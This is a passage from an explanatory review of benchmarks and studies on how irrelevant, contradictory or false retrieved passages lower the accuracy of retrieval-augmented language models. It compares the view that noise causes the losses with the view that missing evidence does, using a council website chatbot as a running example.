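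Changed documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine models, although the abstract describes them as "consistently being the weakest point regardless of generator size or architecture". The exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with real search results. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and Qwen3-32B handled changed documents slightly worse than Qwen3-14B.

Some of the low document scores may come from a conflict between the instructions and the scoring. The prompt tells the model to answer strictly from the documents and to reply "no such info" if they aren't related to the question. If a model knows a company's revenue from training and receives a passage with that figure deleted, it scores 0 for following the prompt and declining to answer, because the definition requires it to give the answer it knows. A careful operator might prefer that the model decline,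 which Zeng and colleagues count as a failure. How much this lowers the scores depends on how many of the questions each model could answer from memory.

The results with real search are harder to dismiss. No model met the standard on more than 60.2 percent of responses, even though three well-regarded embedding models did the searching and nobody had planted any passages. But a response may have failed because the search missed the gold passage, the model misread it, or the automatic grader rejected a correct answer in different words. The score is therefore a better measure of how often a whole system fails than of how much harm distractors do.

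### Whether written distractors are too hard

Sceptics can accept all of these scores and still doubt that they predict failures in practice. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote most of NoisyBench's hard negatives under an instruction to make the problems harder, whereas the irrelevant passages a search engine returns resemble the question only because they share its words or subject. If generated distractors are harder than retrieved ones, NoisyBench overstates how much accuracy models lose in practice.

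One published example suggests that some of the written distractors do more than distract. In a BBQ question, two parents refuse to sign a permission slip, and the model must choose which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. According to the model's own reasoning, the distractor included a story in which one parent, Noor, listens to her husband and accepts his view. A model that relies on the story is arguably using the evidence it was given, but the benchmark marks its answer wrong. In another trace, a model refers to an instruction that each document advocates one of the answer options, which would make such documents misleading rather than irrelevant.

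Tests with less contrived material tend to find smaller effects in newer models. DisastQA's distractors came from an existing collection, and most models lost only 3 to 6 points on multiple choice. *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared models given up to ten retrieved passages. Older and weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Mistral-7B did worse as the number of passages grew, but stronger ones such as Qwen3 handled all ten.

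Extra text does not always harm performance in other tasks, either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models logic puzzles with a four-step solution and added irrelevant rules. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least three still solved every puzzle with 128. One exception, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64. The puzzles involve no search or competing sources, so these results are evidence only against the idea that any clutter confuses a model.

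Those who consider the weakness serious can reply that the largest losses in NoisyBench don't depend on Gemini's writing. The document datasets came with their own hard negatives, and those in SealQA look like ordinary web pages. One question asks who holds the record for the most Grammy wins for album of the year. The input opens with the more popular answer, a post saying that Taylor Swift now has the most wins, with four, followed by comments that mostly complain about her latest win. The better answer, that a sound engineer named Serban Ghenea has five, appears further down. Pham et al. (2026) report in *SealQA* that noisy search results can mislead even advanced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

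Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, searched Wikipedia for distractors with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. They used a language model to remove any passage that contained the answer, and the remaining passages served as hard negatives. They then placed a gold passage among distractors in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and replaced filler or random passages with hard negatives while keeping the length fixed. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard negatives among the distractors rose from zero to 10 percent, and only a little more as it rose to 100 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58 percent of the total loss came in that first tenth.

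Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by the way a model distributes its attention. When it writes the next word, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The gold passage's share of the attention is

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

where *p* is the proportion of distractors that are hard negatives. The term *a* is the attention that the distractors would draw, relative to the gold passage, if all of them were weak, and *b* is what they would draw if all were hard. The rest of the prompt accounts for *c*. Because hard negatives resemble the question, *b* is much larger than *a*, so even a small *p* makes the denominator much larger.

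In their example with 100 distractors, making 10 of them hard cuts the gold passage's share by 76 percent. If *a* and *b* are large enough that the other terms can be ignored, *b* must be about 33 times *a*. Making all 100 hard would then cut the share by 97 percent, so the first 10 account for more than three-quarters of that drop.

The experiment counters the claim that only written distractors lower accuracy, but its inputs were unusually long. Each passage had 100 to 150 tokens, so a tenth of a 128,000-token input is roughly 100 hard negatives. A research system that gathers documents over many searches might collect that many, but Hillford's website, with its five passages, never would. The 58 percent figure also measures how early the loss occurs, not how large it is.

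The clearest figures for short inputs come from an old model, LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* reports that it answered 43.2 percent of questions correctly with one gold passage, but at most 26.6 percent when nine retrieved noise passages were added. To find out how much written distractors exaggerate the loss in current models, researchers would have to test each model on the same questions with written and retrieved distractors, keeping the input length the same and always including the gold passage.

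## The view that the loss is modest and missing evidence matters more

Other researchers doubt that noise is the main problem. They say that tests like NoisyBench give models material no ordinary search would return, and that current models handle the results of a good search fairly well. In their view, wrong answers usually occur because the search never found the evidence. If Hillford's chatbot gives the wrong closing time because the page with the opening hours wasn't among its five passages, the council needs better search, and a model that resists distractors better won't help much.

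### Eleven models with ordinary search results

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested how models handle real search results. They object that earlier studies built their noisy inputs artificially, whereas real systems usually search credible collections such as Wikipedia or trusted news sites. They took 1,500 questions, 500 from each of three public datasets, split Wikipedia into 20 million passages, and gave each model the top results without adding any noise.

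They searched with both BM25 and an embedding model, and supplied 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages. They ordered the passages by the search engine's ranking, in reverse, or at random. The 11 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Eight are open-weight, from the Llama, Mistral and Command families, and the proprietary ones are GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Cao and colleagues compared each model's results question by question, using three measures:

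- The no-degradation rate is the share of tests in which the model does at least as well with documents as it did on the same question without them.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of tests in which the model does at least as well with a given number of passages as with every smaller number. A question that it gets right with 5 passages and wrong with 10 fails at 10.
- Retrieval order robustness is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on one question when the same passages appear in different orders. If all three orders give a right answer, or all three a wrong one, the result is 1. If one order gives a different result from the other two, it is about 0.06. The published figure is the average.

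With a plain prompt, every model scored above 80 percent on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90 percent. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much about whether it does harm, how many passages to fetch, or how to order them.

They also tried two longer prompting strategies. In one, the model drafts an answer from memory and then sees that draft alongside the documents. This made models more robust but limited their gains from retrieval. In the other, the model picks out the relevant passages and answers from those alone.

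The scores are less reassuring than they look, because an answer that is always wrong counts as robust. A model that never got a question right would score 100 percent on all three measures. This helps explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher for robustness than the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model answers more questions correctly from memory, so more of its answers can change from right to wrong.

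The measures also don't show why an answer got worse. The model may have received the gold passage but relied on a distractor, or the search may have missed the gold passage.

### Separating lost evidence from distraction

*Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these causes. Researchers first check whether all the annotated evidence reached the model. If accuracy falls only on questions where some evidence was missing, the search is the main problem. If it also falls where all the evidence was present, part of the problem is how the model reads the passages or how the software arranges them.

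This check matters most in experiments that create noise by replacing passages, since a replacement can remove the gold passage as well as add irrelevant text. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) asked FLAN-T5-base, a small, old open-weight model, 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a probability of 10, 20 or 30 percent, and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

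| Chance of replacement (%) | Prompts containing the answer (%) | Mean F1 | F1 divided by the share of prompts containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.2 | 0.548 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 60.4 | 0.485 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 54.1 | 0.442 | 0.82 |

As replacement with random passages rose from 10 to 30 percent, F1 and the share of prompts containing the answer both fell by 19 percent, so lost evidence could account for the whole decline in F1. If the random passages had also distracted the model, F1 should have fallen more. But random text is the mildest kind of noise, and results from one small model are weak evidence of how current models would handle hard negatives.

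Distraction may explain a drop in F1 in another of Muthyam's experiments, but Muthyam also names truncation as a possible cause. When the system fetched five passages instead of three, the share of prompts containing the answer rose from 74.9 to 79.6 percent, but F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.426. The model could read only 512 tokens, and the software cut off anything beyond that. Because the question came after the passages, some of the longer prompts may have lost part or all of the question.

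Results from much newer models support the position more strongly. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files, many of them more than 100 pages long. The models received images of either the gold pages or the three pages that a search ranked highest. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 6 and 8 points lower with the search results than with the gold pages. When they were given the whole document, which included every gold page among many irrelevant ones, they scored only 2 to 5 points lower than with the gold pages alone. They did better with the whole document than with the three search results, which suggests that the search missed pages they needed.

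Two older proprietary models did much worse. With the whole document, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.4 points lower than with the gold pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.0 points lower. Missing evidence can't explain these losses, but irrelevant pages may not be the only cause, because the models processed long documents in batches and then combined the results, which could have lost details.

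Missing evidence also doesn't explain most of the wrong answers on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7 percent with the gold pages alone and 74.9 percent with search, so it fell about 18 points short of a perfect score with ideal evidence and about 25 points short with search. Most of the shortfall came from trouble reading the charts and tables or reasoning about them, which neither better search nor less noise would fix.

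### Supplied articles against searched ones

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) takes this position. Its main experiment uses news questions that each need two to four facts from different articles. In the supplied condition, the model received every article containing a needed fact, mixed with 20 others chosen at random, for about 58,000 tokens in total. In the search condition, software split a collection of 609 articles into 6,296 passages and fetched those most similar to the question.

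Across 2,255 questions, the top ten passages that search returned contained at least one needed fact 82 percent of the time but every needed fact only 19 percent of the time. A question that compares two news reports may closely resemble one of them and hardly resemble the other.

Banerjee and colleagues then asked three proprietary models 50 questions each and three open-weight models 200 each. They prompted the models to answer and cite every line that supported the answer. An answer counts as correct in the table's last column only if the model also cited all the annotated evidence.

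| Model | Correct, articles supplied (%) | Correct, 10 passages searched (%) | Correct, 200 passages searched (%) | Correct with all evidence cited, articles supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 60.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 48.0 | 74.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 44.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5 | 52.5 | 74.0 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 2.0 |
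| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 48.2 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 5.5 |

The proprietary models scored 26 to 34 points lower with ten passages found by search than with supplied articles. The open-weight models scored from about 13 to 36 points lower.

These gaps reflect more than missing evidence, because the two conditions differ in several ways. In the supplied condition, the right articles are always among roughly two dozen, while the search has to find them among 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the gap as a matched comparison. The 20 extra articles in the supplied condition were also random, whereas a search fills the prompt with the passages that most resemble the question, many of which are probably hard negatives. And the models read whole articles in the supplied condition but only fragments after a search. Some of the loss that the title attributes to retrieval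 may therefore come from distraction.

The results with 200 passages help separate these effects. The search found every needed fact for 90 percent of the 50 questions given to the proprietary models, up from 28 percent with ten passages. These models recovered more than half of the gap, as expected if missing evidence caused much of the loss, but still scored 8 to 12 points lower than with supplied articles. Nemotron, the weakest of the six, didn't improve at all. Without the instruction to cite, it rose from 43.5 to 51.0 percent, still far below the 75.5 percent it reached with supplied articles, so reading was clearly a bottleneck for this model as well.

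Banerjee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using questions about research papers. Models received either full papers or three paragraphs returned by a search, and both conditions drew on the same 11 papers. On questions that the papers could answer, five proprietary models scored 5 to 13 points higher with the full papers than with the search results in the better of two layouts. For the three open-weight models, the difference was 7 to 24 points. The proprietary models were tested on only 38 of these questions, so GPT-5's 5-point difference amounts to about two questions.

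Many of the failures with search were abstentions. The proprietary models declined to answer 24 to 40 percent of these answerable questions when given the search results, compared with 13 to 18 percent when given the full papers. An abstention counts as a failure even when the search missed the right paragraph.

In the news experiment, the models also often answered correctly without citing all the evidence. With the articles supplied, GPT-5 answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, but only 28 percent both correctly and with complete citations. Across the six models, the gap between these two rates ranged from 43 to 74 points. Search can't be the cause, since the prompt included every needed article.

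The scoring is strict, so a model that used two facts but cited only one fails. The instruction to cite also changed the answers, lowering gpt-oss-120b's accuracy with supplied articles from 75 to 54 percent and raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 68 to 82 percent. Still, someone who needs to check answers against their sources would find it hard to accept that reading isn't a bottleneck.

### How little retrieval adds for larger models

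Retrieval may also matter less to a strong model because the model already knows many of the answers. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG in the Wild*, searched a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, including web pages, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. They gave seven models the top five passages for questions from six datasets.

One of these, MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Across its four subject groups, retrieval raised the accuracy of the small Llama-3.2-3B by 3 to 10 points. The change ranged from -0.5 to +1.8 points for the larger Qwen3-32B and from -1 to +0.2 points for GPT-4o.

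These results support the view that ordinary search results do strong models little overall harm, but they give weaker support to the idea that better search is the remedy. Xu and colleagues also tried fetching 30 passages, sorting them with a second model and keeping the best five, which helped little. Sorting can't recover a passage the original search missed, so a better search system might still help more.

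Retrieval helped much more on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With all sources available, GPT-4o's score rose by 35 percent and Qwen3-32B's more than tripled. (These are relative gains, and Qwen3-32B can't have started above about 30 percent.)

The SimpleQA results are also evidence against the view that noise is harmless. When Xu and colleagues restricted the search to PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, GPT-4o scored 25 percent below its closed-book result and Qwen3-32B scored 86 percent below. Missing evidence can't explain these drops, because the closed-book condition supplies no evidence either. The models answered some questions correctly without passages but failed to do so when given passages from the wrong source, even though the prompt included a warning that passages might be unrelated.

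### Right answers that retrieval turns wrong

Those who consider noise a serious weakness reply that a good average can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from memory. With documents, it corrects 25 wrong answers and spoils 10 right ones. Accuracy rises from 50 to 65 percent, and the no-degradation rate is 90 percent, as good as almost any model in the 11-model study. But the model now gives wrong answers to one in five of the questions it answered correctly from memory.

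Cao and colleagues found such trade-offs in their results and regard them as a real drawback. They warn that users can't predict which answers will get worse, and that the remaining 10 percent may be a problem in high-stakes work. They also use their measures to distinguish models with similar accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about equally well with documents, but GPT-4o was more consistent, so Cao and colleagues consider it the better choice in practice. The small changes in MMLU scores that Xu and colleagues report could mean that retrieval changed few answers, or that it likewise corrected some and spoiled about as many.

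Other work challenges the claim that most errors come from evidence the model never saw. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 2,758 wrong answers from a system that chooses which paragraphs to read. In 1,510 of them (55 percent), the system had read every necessary paragraph. That share is probably too high, because the scoring also marks correct answers wrong if their wording differs from the reference. In the other 45 percent, the system skipped at least one necessary paragraph that was available to it, so those errors aren't purely search failures.

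Improving the search can also reveal errors that missing evidence had hidden. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), a method that found more of the needed passages also increased reasoning errors, from 9 to 26 percent with one search model and from 8 to 21 percent with another. Some occurred because the system settled on an answer before it had enough evidence. On one set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose only from 44.9 to 50.2 percent.

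*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that in 27.3 percent of the steps in its multi-step questions, the search found the expected passage but the passage didn't contain the needed fact. Re-sorting the search results raised accuracy by 25.3 percent where the right passage had been missing, but better retrieval made almost no difference where the passage lacked the fact. For example, if Hillford's page on the recycling centre leaves out the Saturday hours, the council has to add them to the page.

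## Which kinds of noise do the damage

The two studies used different kinds of noise. Lee and colleagues found large accuracy losses on NoisyBench, where a model wrote most of the hard negatives. Cao and colleagues found that retrieval rarely does harm, but they gave their models whatever a Wikipedia search returned. To learn whether the kind of noise explains the different results, researchers would need to give the same models the same questions and change only the noise.

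Yang and colleagues released RAGStress in October 2026. In their results, false statements reduce accuracy a great deal, while clutter has very little effect.

### Thirteen versions of each document

Yang and colleagues turned each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, which cover 57 subjects, into a short reference article that repeats the question, lists all four options and gives the correct answer with its letter. Claude 3 Haiku, a small proprietary model, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at subtle, moderate and obvious levels. Including the clean versions, there are 182,546 documents.

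The model planted a false answer by swapping the correct option for a wrong one and leaving the rest of the article unchanged. It created a contradiction by keeping the correct answer and adding a statement that a different option is right. It altered a figure by dropping, adding or transposing a digit in the correct answer while keeping the answer's letter.

Yang and colleagues describe the fourth kind, filler, in two conflicting ways. They define it as text that replaces the article's content, but in their appendix they say the model added two or three off-topic sentences and kept the correct answer. The scores fit the appendix. Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly with filler and only 42.3 percent from memory, so the answer must still have been in the article. The filler condition therefore tests the effect of clutter around evidence that is still present.

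Each search covers only one kind of damage at one level and returns five passages. Only one article about each question qualifies, so the other passages come from articles about other questions.

Five models each answered 700 of the questions in all 15 conditions: the 12 damaged conditions, the clean condition, the closed-book condition, and a mixed collection in which the search could return any version of an article. This produced 52,500 answers.

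### What each kind costs

The table shows the range across the five models. The four rows for damaged articles average the three levels of severity.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Drop from clean (points) | Median drop (points) | Models below their closed-book score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.6 to 100.0 | – | – | 0 |
| Filler | 94.0 to 99.3 | 0.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Altered figures | 88.6 to 96.2 | 3.5 to 10.0 | 7.2 | 0 |
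| Contradictions | 31.7 to 89.2 | 10.5 to 66.9 | 48.4 | 4 |
| False answers | 27.2 to 74.7 | 25.0 to 71.4 | 49.5 | 5 |
| Mixed collection | 74.7 to 95.0 | 4.7 to 23.9 | 17.0 | 2 |

The clean scores are so high because each clean article contains the letter of the right answer, so a model can get full marks by finding the article and copying the letter.

The same feature makes altered figures look safer than they are. Suppose the right option is "C) 100 mg" and the damaged article has "C) 10 mg". The model can still answer C and be marked correct, but someone who asked it an open question about the dose would get the wrong one. A test with open questions would measure how much harm such errors do.

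Llama 3.1 8B's 71.4-point drop with false answers combines two losses, because the model loses the true answer and also reads a false one. Comparing its scores with its closed-book score roughly separates the two. The model scored 98.6 percent with clean articles, 42.3 percent from memory and 27.2 percent with false answers, so losing the evidence would account for about 56 points of the drop and the false statement for about 15. For Qwen3-32B, which knew far more of the answers from memory, losing the evidence would account for about 17 points and the false statement for about 53. By this estimate, false statements harmed Qwen3-32B more than Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had the largest total drop.

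Adding a contradiction leaves the true answer in the article, so the added statement must cause the whole loss in accuracy. But a reader with no other knowledge can't tell which of the two statements is right, and would average 50 percent by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.0 percent, Qwen3-32B 42.1 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 31.7 percent. Scores below 50 percent suggest that a model tended to choose the false statement, perhaps because it came last.

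### Moderate contradictions

Moderate contradictions did more damage than subtle or obvious ones. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 59.0 percent with subtle contradictions, 49.6 percent with moderate ones and 58.8 percent with obvious ones. Four of the models followed this pattern, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to 89 percent at all three levels.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the dip, although Yang and colleagues warn that it may be within the margin of error for some models. Their published intervals for moderate and obvious contradictions don't overlap for any of the four models. The wording of the contradictions is a more likely explanation. Subtle contradictions are hedged and obvious ones are stated flatly, and the moderate ones may sound confident enough to persuade without arousing suspicion. Claude 3 Haiku may also have written more convincing text when the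 prompt asked for moderate damage. No human readers checked whether the three levels match how noticeable the errors are.

The scoring may exaggerate the losses from contradictions. Software took the first letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so a model that began by describing the conflict could lose the point even if it settled on the right option. A model that abstained also lost the point, although abstaining is sensible when an article contradicts itself.

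There are other reasons not to read the scores as failure rates. A single model wrote all the noise, and two of the five tested models belong to the same Claude family. Each article also repeats its test question, so it matches the question far more closely than a page on Hillford's website would match a resident's query. Yang and colleagues say that RAGStress can be used to compare kinds of noise but not to forecast how often a real system will fail. The comparison looks sound, because these faults seem unlikely to produce a gap of almost 50 points between the median losses from filler and from false answers.

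### When correct versions remain available

Real collections rarely consist entirely of false pages. The mixed condition is closer to an unaudited collection, since the five passages retrieved for each question can come from any of the 13 versions of each article. Damaged versions outnumber clean ones by 12 to 1 and fill about 79 percent of the five places, leaving about one clean passage per question.

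This condition is milder than it sounds because articles with filler or altered figures still give the right answer letter. If the four kinds are equally common, a typical set of five passages has three that support only the right answer, one that supports two answers and one that supports only a wrong answer. Most models recovered much of their accuracy under these conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.7 points and DeepSeek R1 lost 8.6.

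But the other three lost 17 to 24 points, though correct passages were probably in the majority. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did worse than with no documents. The mixed result is the better guide for an operator with a poorly maintained collection, while the results for single kinds of damage show what happens when the only page on a subject is wrong.

### Why a model accepts a false passage

When a passage conflicts with what a model learned in training, following the passage is usually right, since organisations add retrieval so that current documents override old knowledge. If Hillford's recycling centre used to close at 6 pm, a model that relied on its training would keep giving that time even after the council published new hours.

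The text of a passage often doesn't show whether it corrects the model's memory or contains a mistake. A false article in RAGStress has the same layout, tone and subject as the true one, and only the answer differs, so both look like equally good sources. Filler contains no competing answer for the model to copy.

In *ClashEval*, an earlier benchmark, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this weighing by varying how false the passage was. They asked more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, years, Olympic records, names and places, each with and without an altered passage. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. For names, they had a model make slight, significant and comical changes, which turned Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

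When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed the passage about 90 percent of the time. Claude Opus therefore did much better on false passages without ignoring more of the true ones. The second comparison matters because a model that ignored every passage would score perfectly on the false ones.

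(An appendix to *ClashEval* puts GPT-4o's rate at 30.4 percent. All the rates there are half of those in the main results, apparently because they divide by all the conflicts, including those where the passage was right.)

Models followed a passage less often when its claim was further from their own answer. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when given a passage with that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the passage had 300 mg. Models also followed the passage less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. This effect varied by subject, and at its strongest, raising that probability by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of following the passage by 4.5 points.

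Models weigh evidence much as a careful person would, deferring to a plausible source when unsure and rejecting an absurd claim. Errors that look plausible are therefore the dangerous ones. For example, a model is more likely to accept an opening time that is two hours off than one in the middle of the night.

RAGStress found no such effect of plausibility for planted false answers. No model's accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the subtle and obvious levels. The two results are compatible because, unlike a tenfold dose, even an obvious false answer in RAGStress is one of the four options that the question's author wrote to be believable.

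Like RAGStress, *ClashEval* can't show how often models make mistakes in real use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately filled it with errors. Some of its questions are also faulty. One published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second.

### What training has to do with it

Training may teach models to trust documents, which seems to fit how results have changed over time. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to keep to memory when researchers changed the facts in a passage, whereas most of the models in *ClashEval* followed the passage more often than their memory. Yang and colleagues also treat weighing passages against memory as something a model learns in training.

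But Yang and colleagues also cite Goyal and colleagues (2024), who found that training a model to follow instructions can instead weaken its reliance on the passage. Models in *ClashEval* may also follow passages partly because the standard prompt tells them to use the passage to answer. GPT-4 followed passages less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement.

Researchers have also studied how attention heads, the components that set the attention weights, affect whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews this work. An early study found that some heads promote the answer in the passage and others promote the answer from memory. A later one found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably.

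Newer models still tend to follow the passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested current models on several sets of conflicting documents, and on all but one set they gave the document's answer in most cases. The most common pattern was "silent adoption", in which a model follows the false document without flagging the conflict. Documents about psychology misled the models most, and the models flagged the conflicts in them least.

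### How many noisy passages it takes

More noise once seemed, paradoxically, to improve accuracy. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding random documents could raise accuracy by up to 35 percent. The study tested four small models from the period, compressed to save memory, on real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia.

Adding a single hard negative to the gold passage lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 56.4 to 42.8 percent. The effect of random passages depended on where the gold passage was. With 14 random passages and the gold passage right before the question, Llama 2's accuracy was 58.6 percent, slightly higher than with no noise. It was 35.3 percent when the gold passage was farthest from the question. Random passages lowered Falcon's accuracy even with the gold passage in the best position.

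The 35 percent is also a relative gain. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 18.7 to 25.3 percent in a test where it received four search results and 15 random passages. Text made of random words helped too, so the benefit can't have come from the content. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may stop the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly, but they leave the explanation open. The effect is probably specific to those models, since random documents lowered scores for the newer models in NoisyBench.

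*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* tested LLaMA-2-7B on 500 questions of the same type, varying the numbers of gold and noise passages. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

| Passages supplied | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 23.6 |
| 1 gold | 43.2 |
| 1 gold, 9 noise | 22.2 to 26.6, depending on position |
| 3 gold, 2 noise | 51.4 |
| 3 gold, 7 noise | 41.8 |
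| Noise only | 8.0 |

With a single gold passage in the worst position among nine noise passages, the model did slightly worse than from memory. With noise alone, it lost about two-thirds of the accuracy it had without documents. Additional gold passages reduced the loss somewhat. The position of the gold passage mattered much less than the noise, changing accuracy by only about 4 points. The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy of that size, since *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* elsewhere gives 47.0 percent for one gold passage. Because the model is so old, the test is weak evidence of the size of the loss today.

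### Mixtures of noise

Real search results contain several kinds of noise at once. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing such mixtures. Each question comes with gold passages and four kinds of noise: misleading passages that give a wrong answer, hard negatives from the same Wikipedia page, off-topic passages, and low-quality passages with garbled text or errors on side points. A model receives ten passages, and GPT-4 grades its answers with partial credit.

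Accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as noise replaced gold passages. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 84.3 percent with ten gold passages and 79.8 percent when half were noise. With one gold passage left it scored 52.2 percent, and with none it scored 14.2 percent, below the 41.2 percent it scored when answering from memory. Zhang and colleagues describe a threshold at 50 percent noise, after which accuracy collapses.

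Accuracy falls slowly at first partly because the gold passages are rewordings of one another. Even when half the passages are noisy, the model still receives the right answer five times. A search of Hillford's website would probably not return it even twice.

A further experiment shows that the number of misleading passages matters more than the total amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues built four mixtures of ten passages each to imitate different search environments. The rows below are ordered from fewest to most misleading passages.

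| Gold passages | Misleading passages | Other noise | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 75.2 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 | 33.6 |

Two of the mixtures have three gold passages and seven noisy ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28 points lower when three of the noisy passages were misleading than when only one was. The main experiment also suggests that misleading passages lower accuracy more than harmless ones do. About a third of its noise is misleading, so a set with seven gold passages and three noisy ones contains about one misleading passage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.8 percent on such sets and 75.2 percent on the mixture in the table's first row, so replacing four gold passages with harmless ones made almost no difference.

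*Magic Mushroom* cites weaker evidence than these numbers for its claim that accuracy suffers serious damage even when only 10 percent of passages are misleading. Zhang and colleagues point to a score of 40.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but that score comes from a system in which the model first decides whether it needs documents. The same system scored 41.5 percent with no noise, so the drop was less than 1 point.

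### What real searches return

If misleading passages cause most of the lost accuracy, resolving the dispute depends on knowing how often searches return them. Zhang and colleagues charted what three search methods found for questions on different subjects. As the searches returned more passages, the share of gold passages fell and the shares of off-topic and unhelpful ones rose. The proportions differed so much between subjects and search methods that no single mixture could represent them all. Their four mixtures are only loosely based on these charts, and they designed the one with four misleading passages as a stress test.

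Cuconasu and colleagues found that the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer for 61 percent of questions with an embedding model and 67 percent with BM25. This favours the view that missing evidence causes the loss of accuracy, although the count is approximate because an answer's words can appear in a passage by coincidence.

*The Distracting Effect* compared strong and weak search systems and showed that better search won't necessarily make the remaining noise less distracting. Within a single set of results, the irrelevant passages that ranked highest were also the most distracting, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, and sorting the results with a second model made the top few even more distracting. Similarly, when Cuconasu and colleagues switched to a search model trained to reject hard negatives, the distractors it let through lowered Llama 2's accuracy slightly more than the previous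 model's distractors had.

The kind of noise explains much of the difference between the two views, but not all of it. A search of Wikipedia mostly returns true statements about the wrong thing, and in RAGStress and *Magic Mushroom* models cope fairly well with passages that offer no false answer. However, scores on NoisyBench's document tests fell by almost 30 points, even though not all the hard negatives in those tests are false. The studies also differ in input length and model age.

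Outdated pages are probably the most common source of false answers in a collection with no deliberately false pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) provides some evidence of their effect under ordinary conditions. It gave seven model configurations the same search results and let them decide whether to open the pages. The models gave outdated answers in 6.4 percent of cases when they read only the short extracts in the results, and in 1.7 percent when they opened a page but didn't cite it. These rates are far below the losses in RAGStress, but they count answers, so they don't show how many of the pages were out of date.

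The rate of outdated answers also depends on how quickly the facts change. On sports questions, open models that read only the extracts gave outdated answers 20.2 percent of the time. Hillford's opening hours change with the seasons, so if the council never takes down its old notices, its website is more like a sports news source than an encyclopedia in this respect.

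## Whether longer reasoning and repeated searching protect the answer

In most of the tests so far, a model received one set of passages and answered from them. Many newer systems are search agents, in which the language model writes queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Those who expect noise to become less of a problem argue that an agent can check a doubtful passage against others. If Hillford's chatbot found the forum post that gives 2 pm as the closing time, it could look for the council's page before replying.

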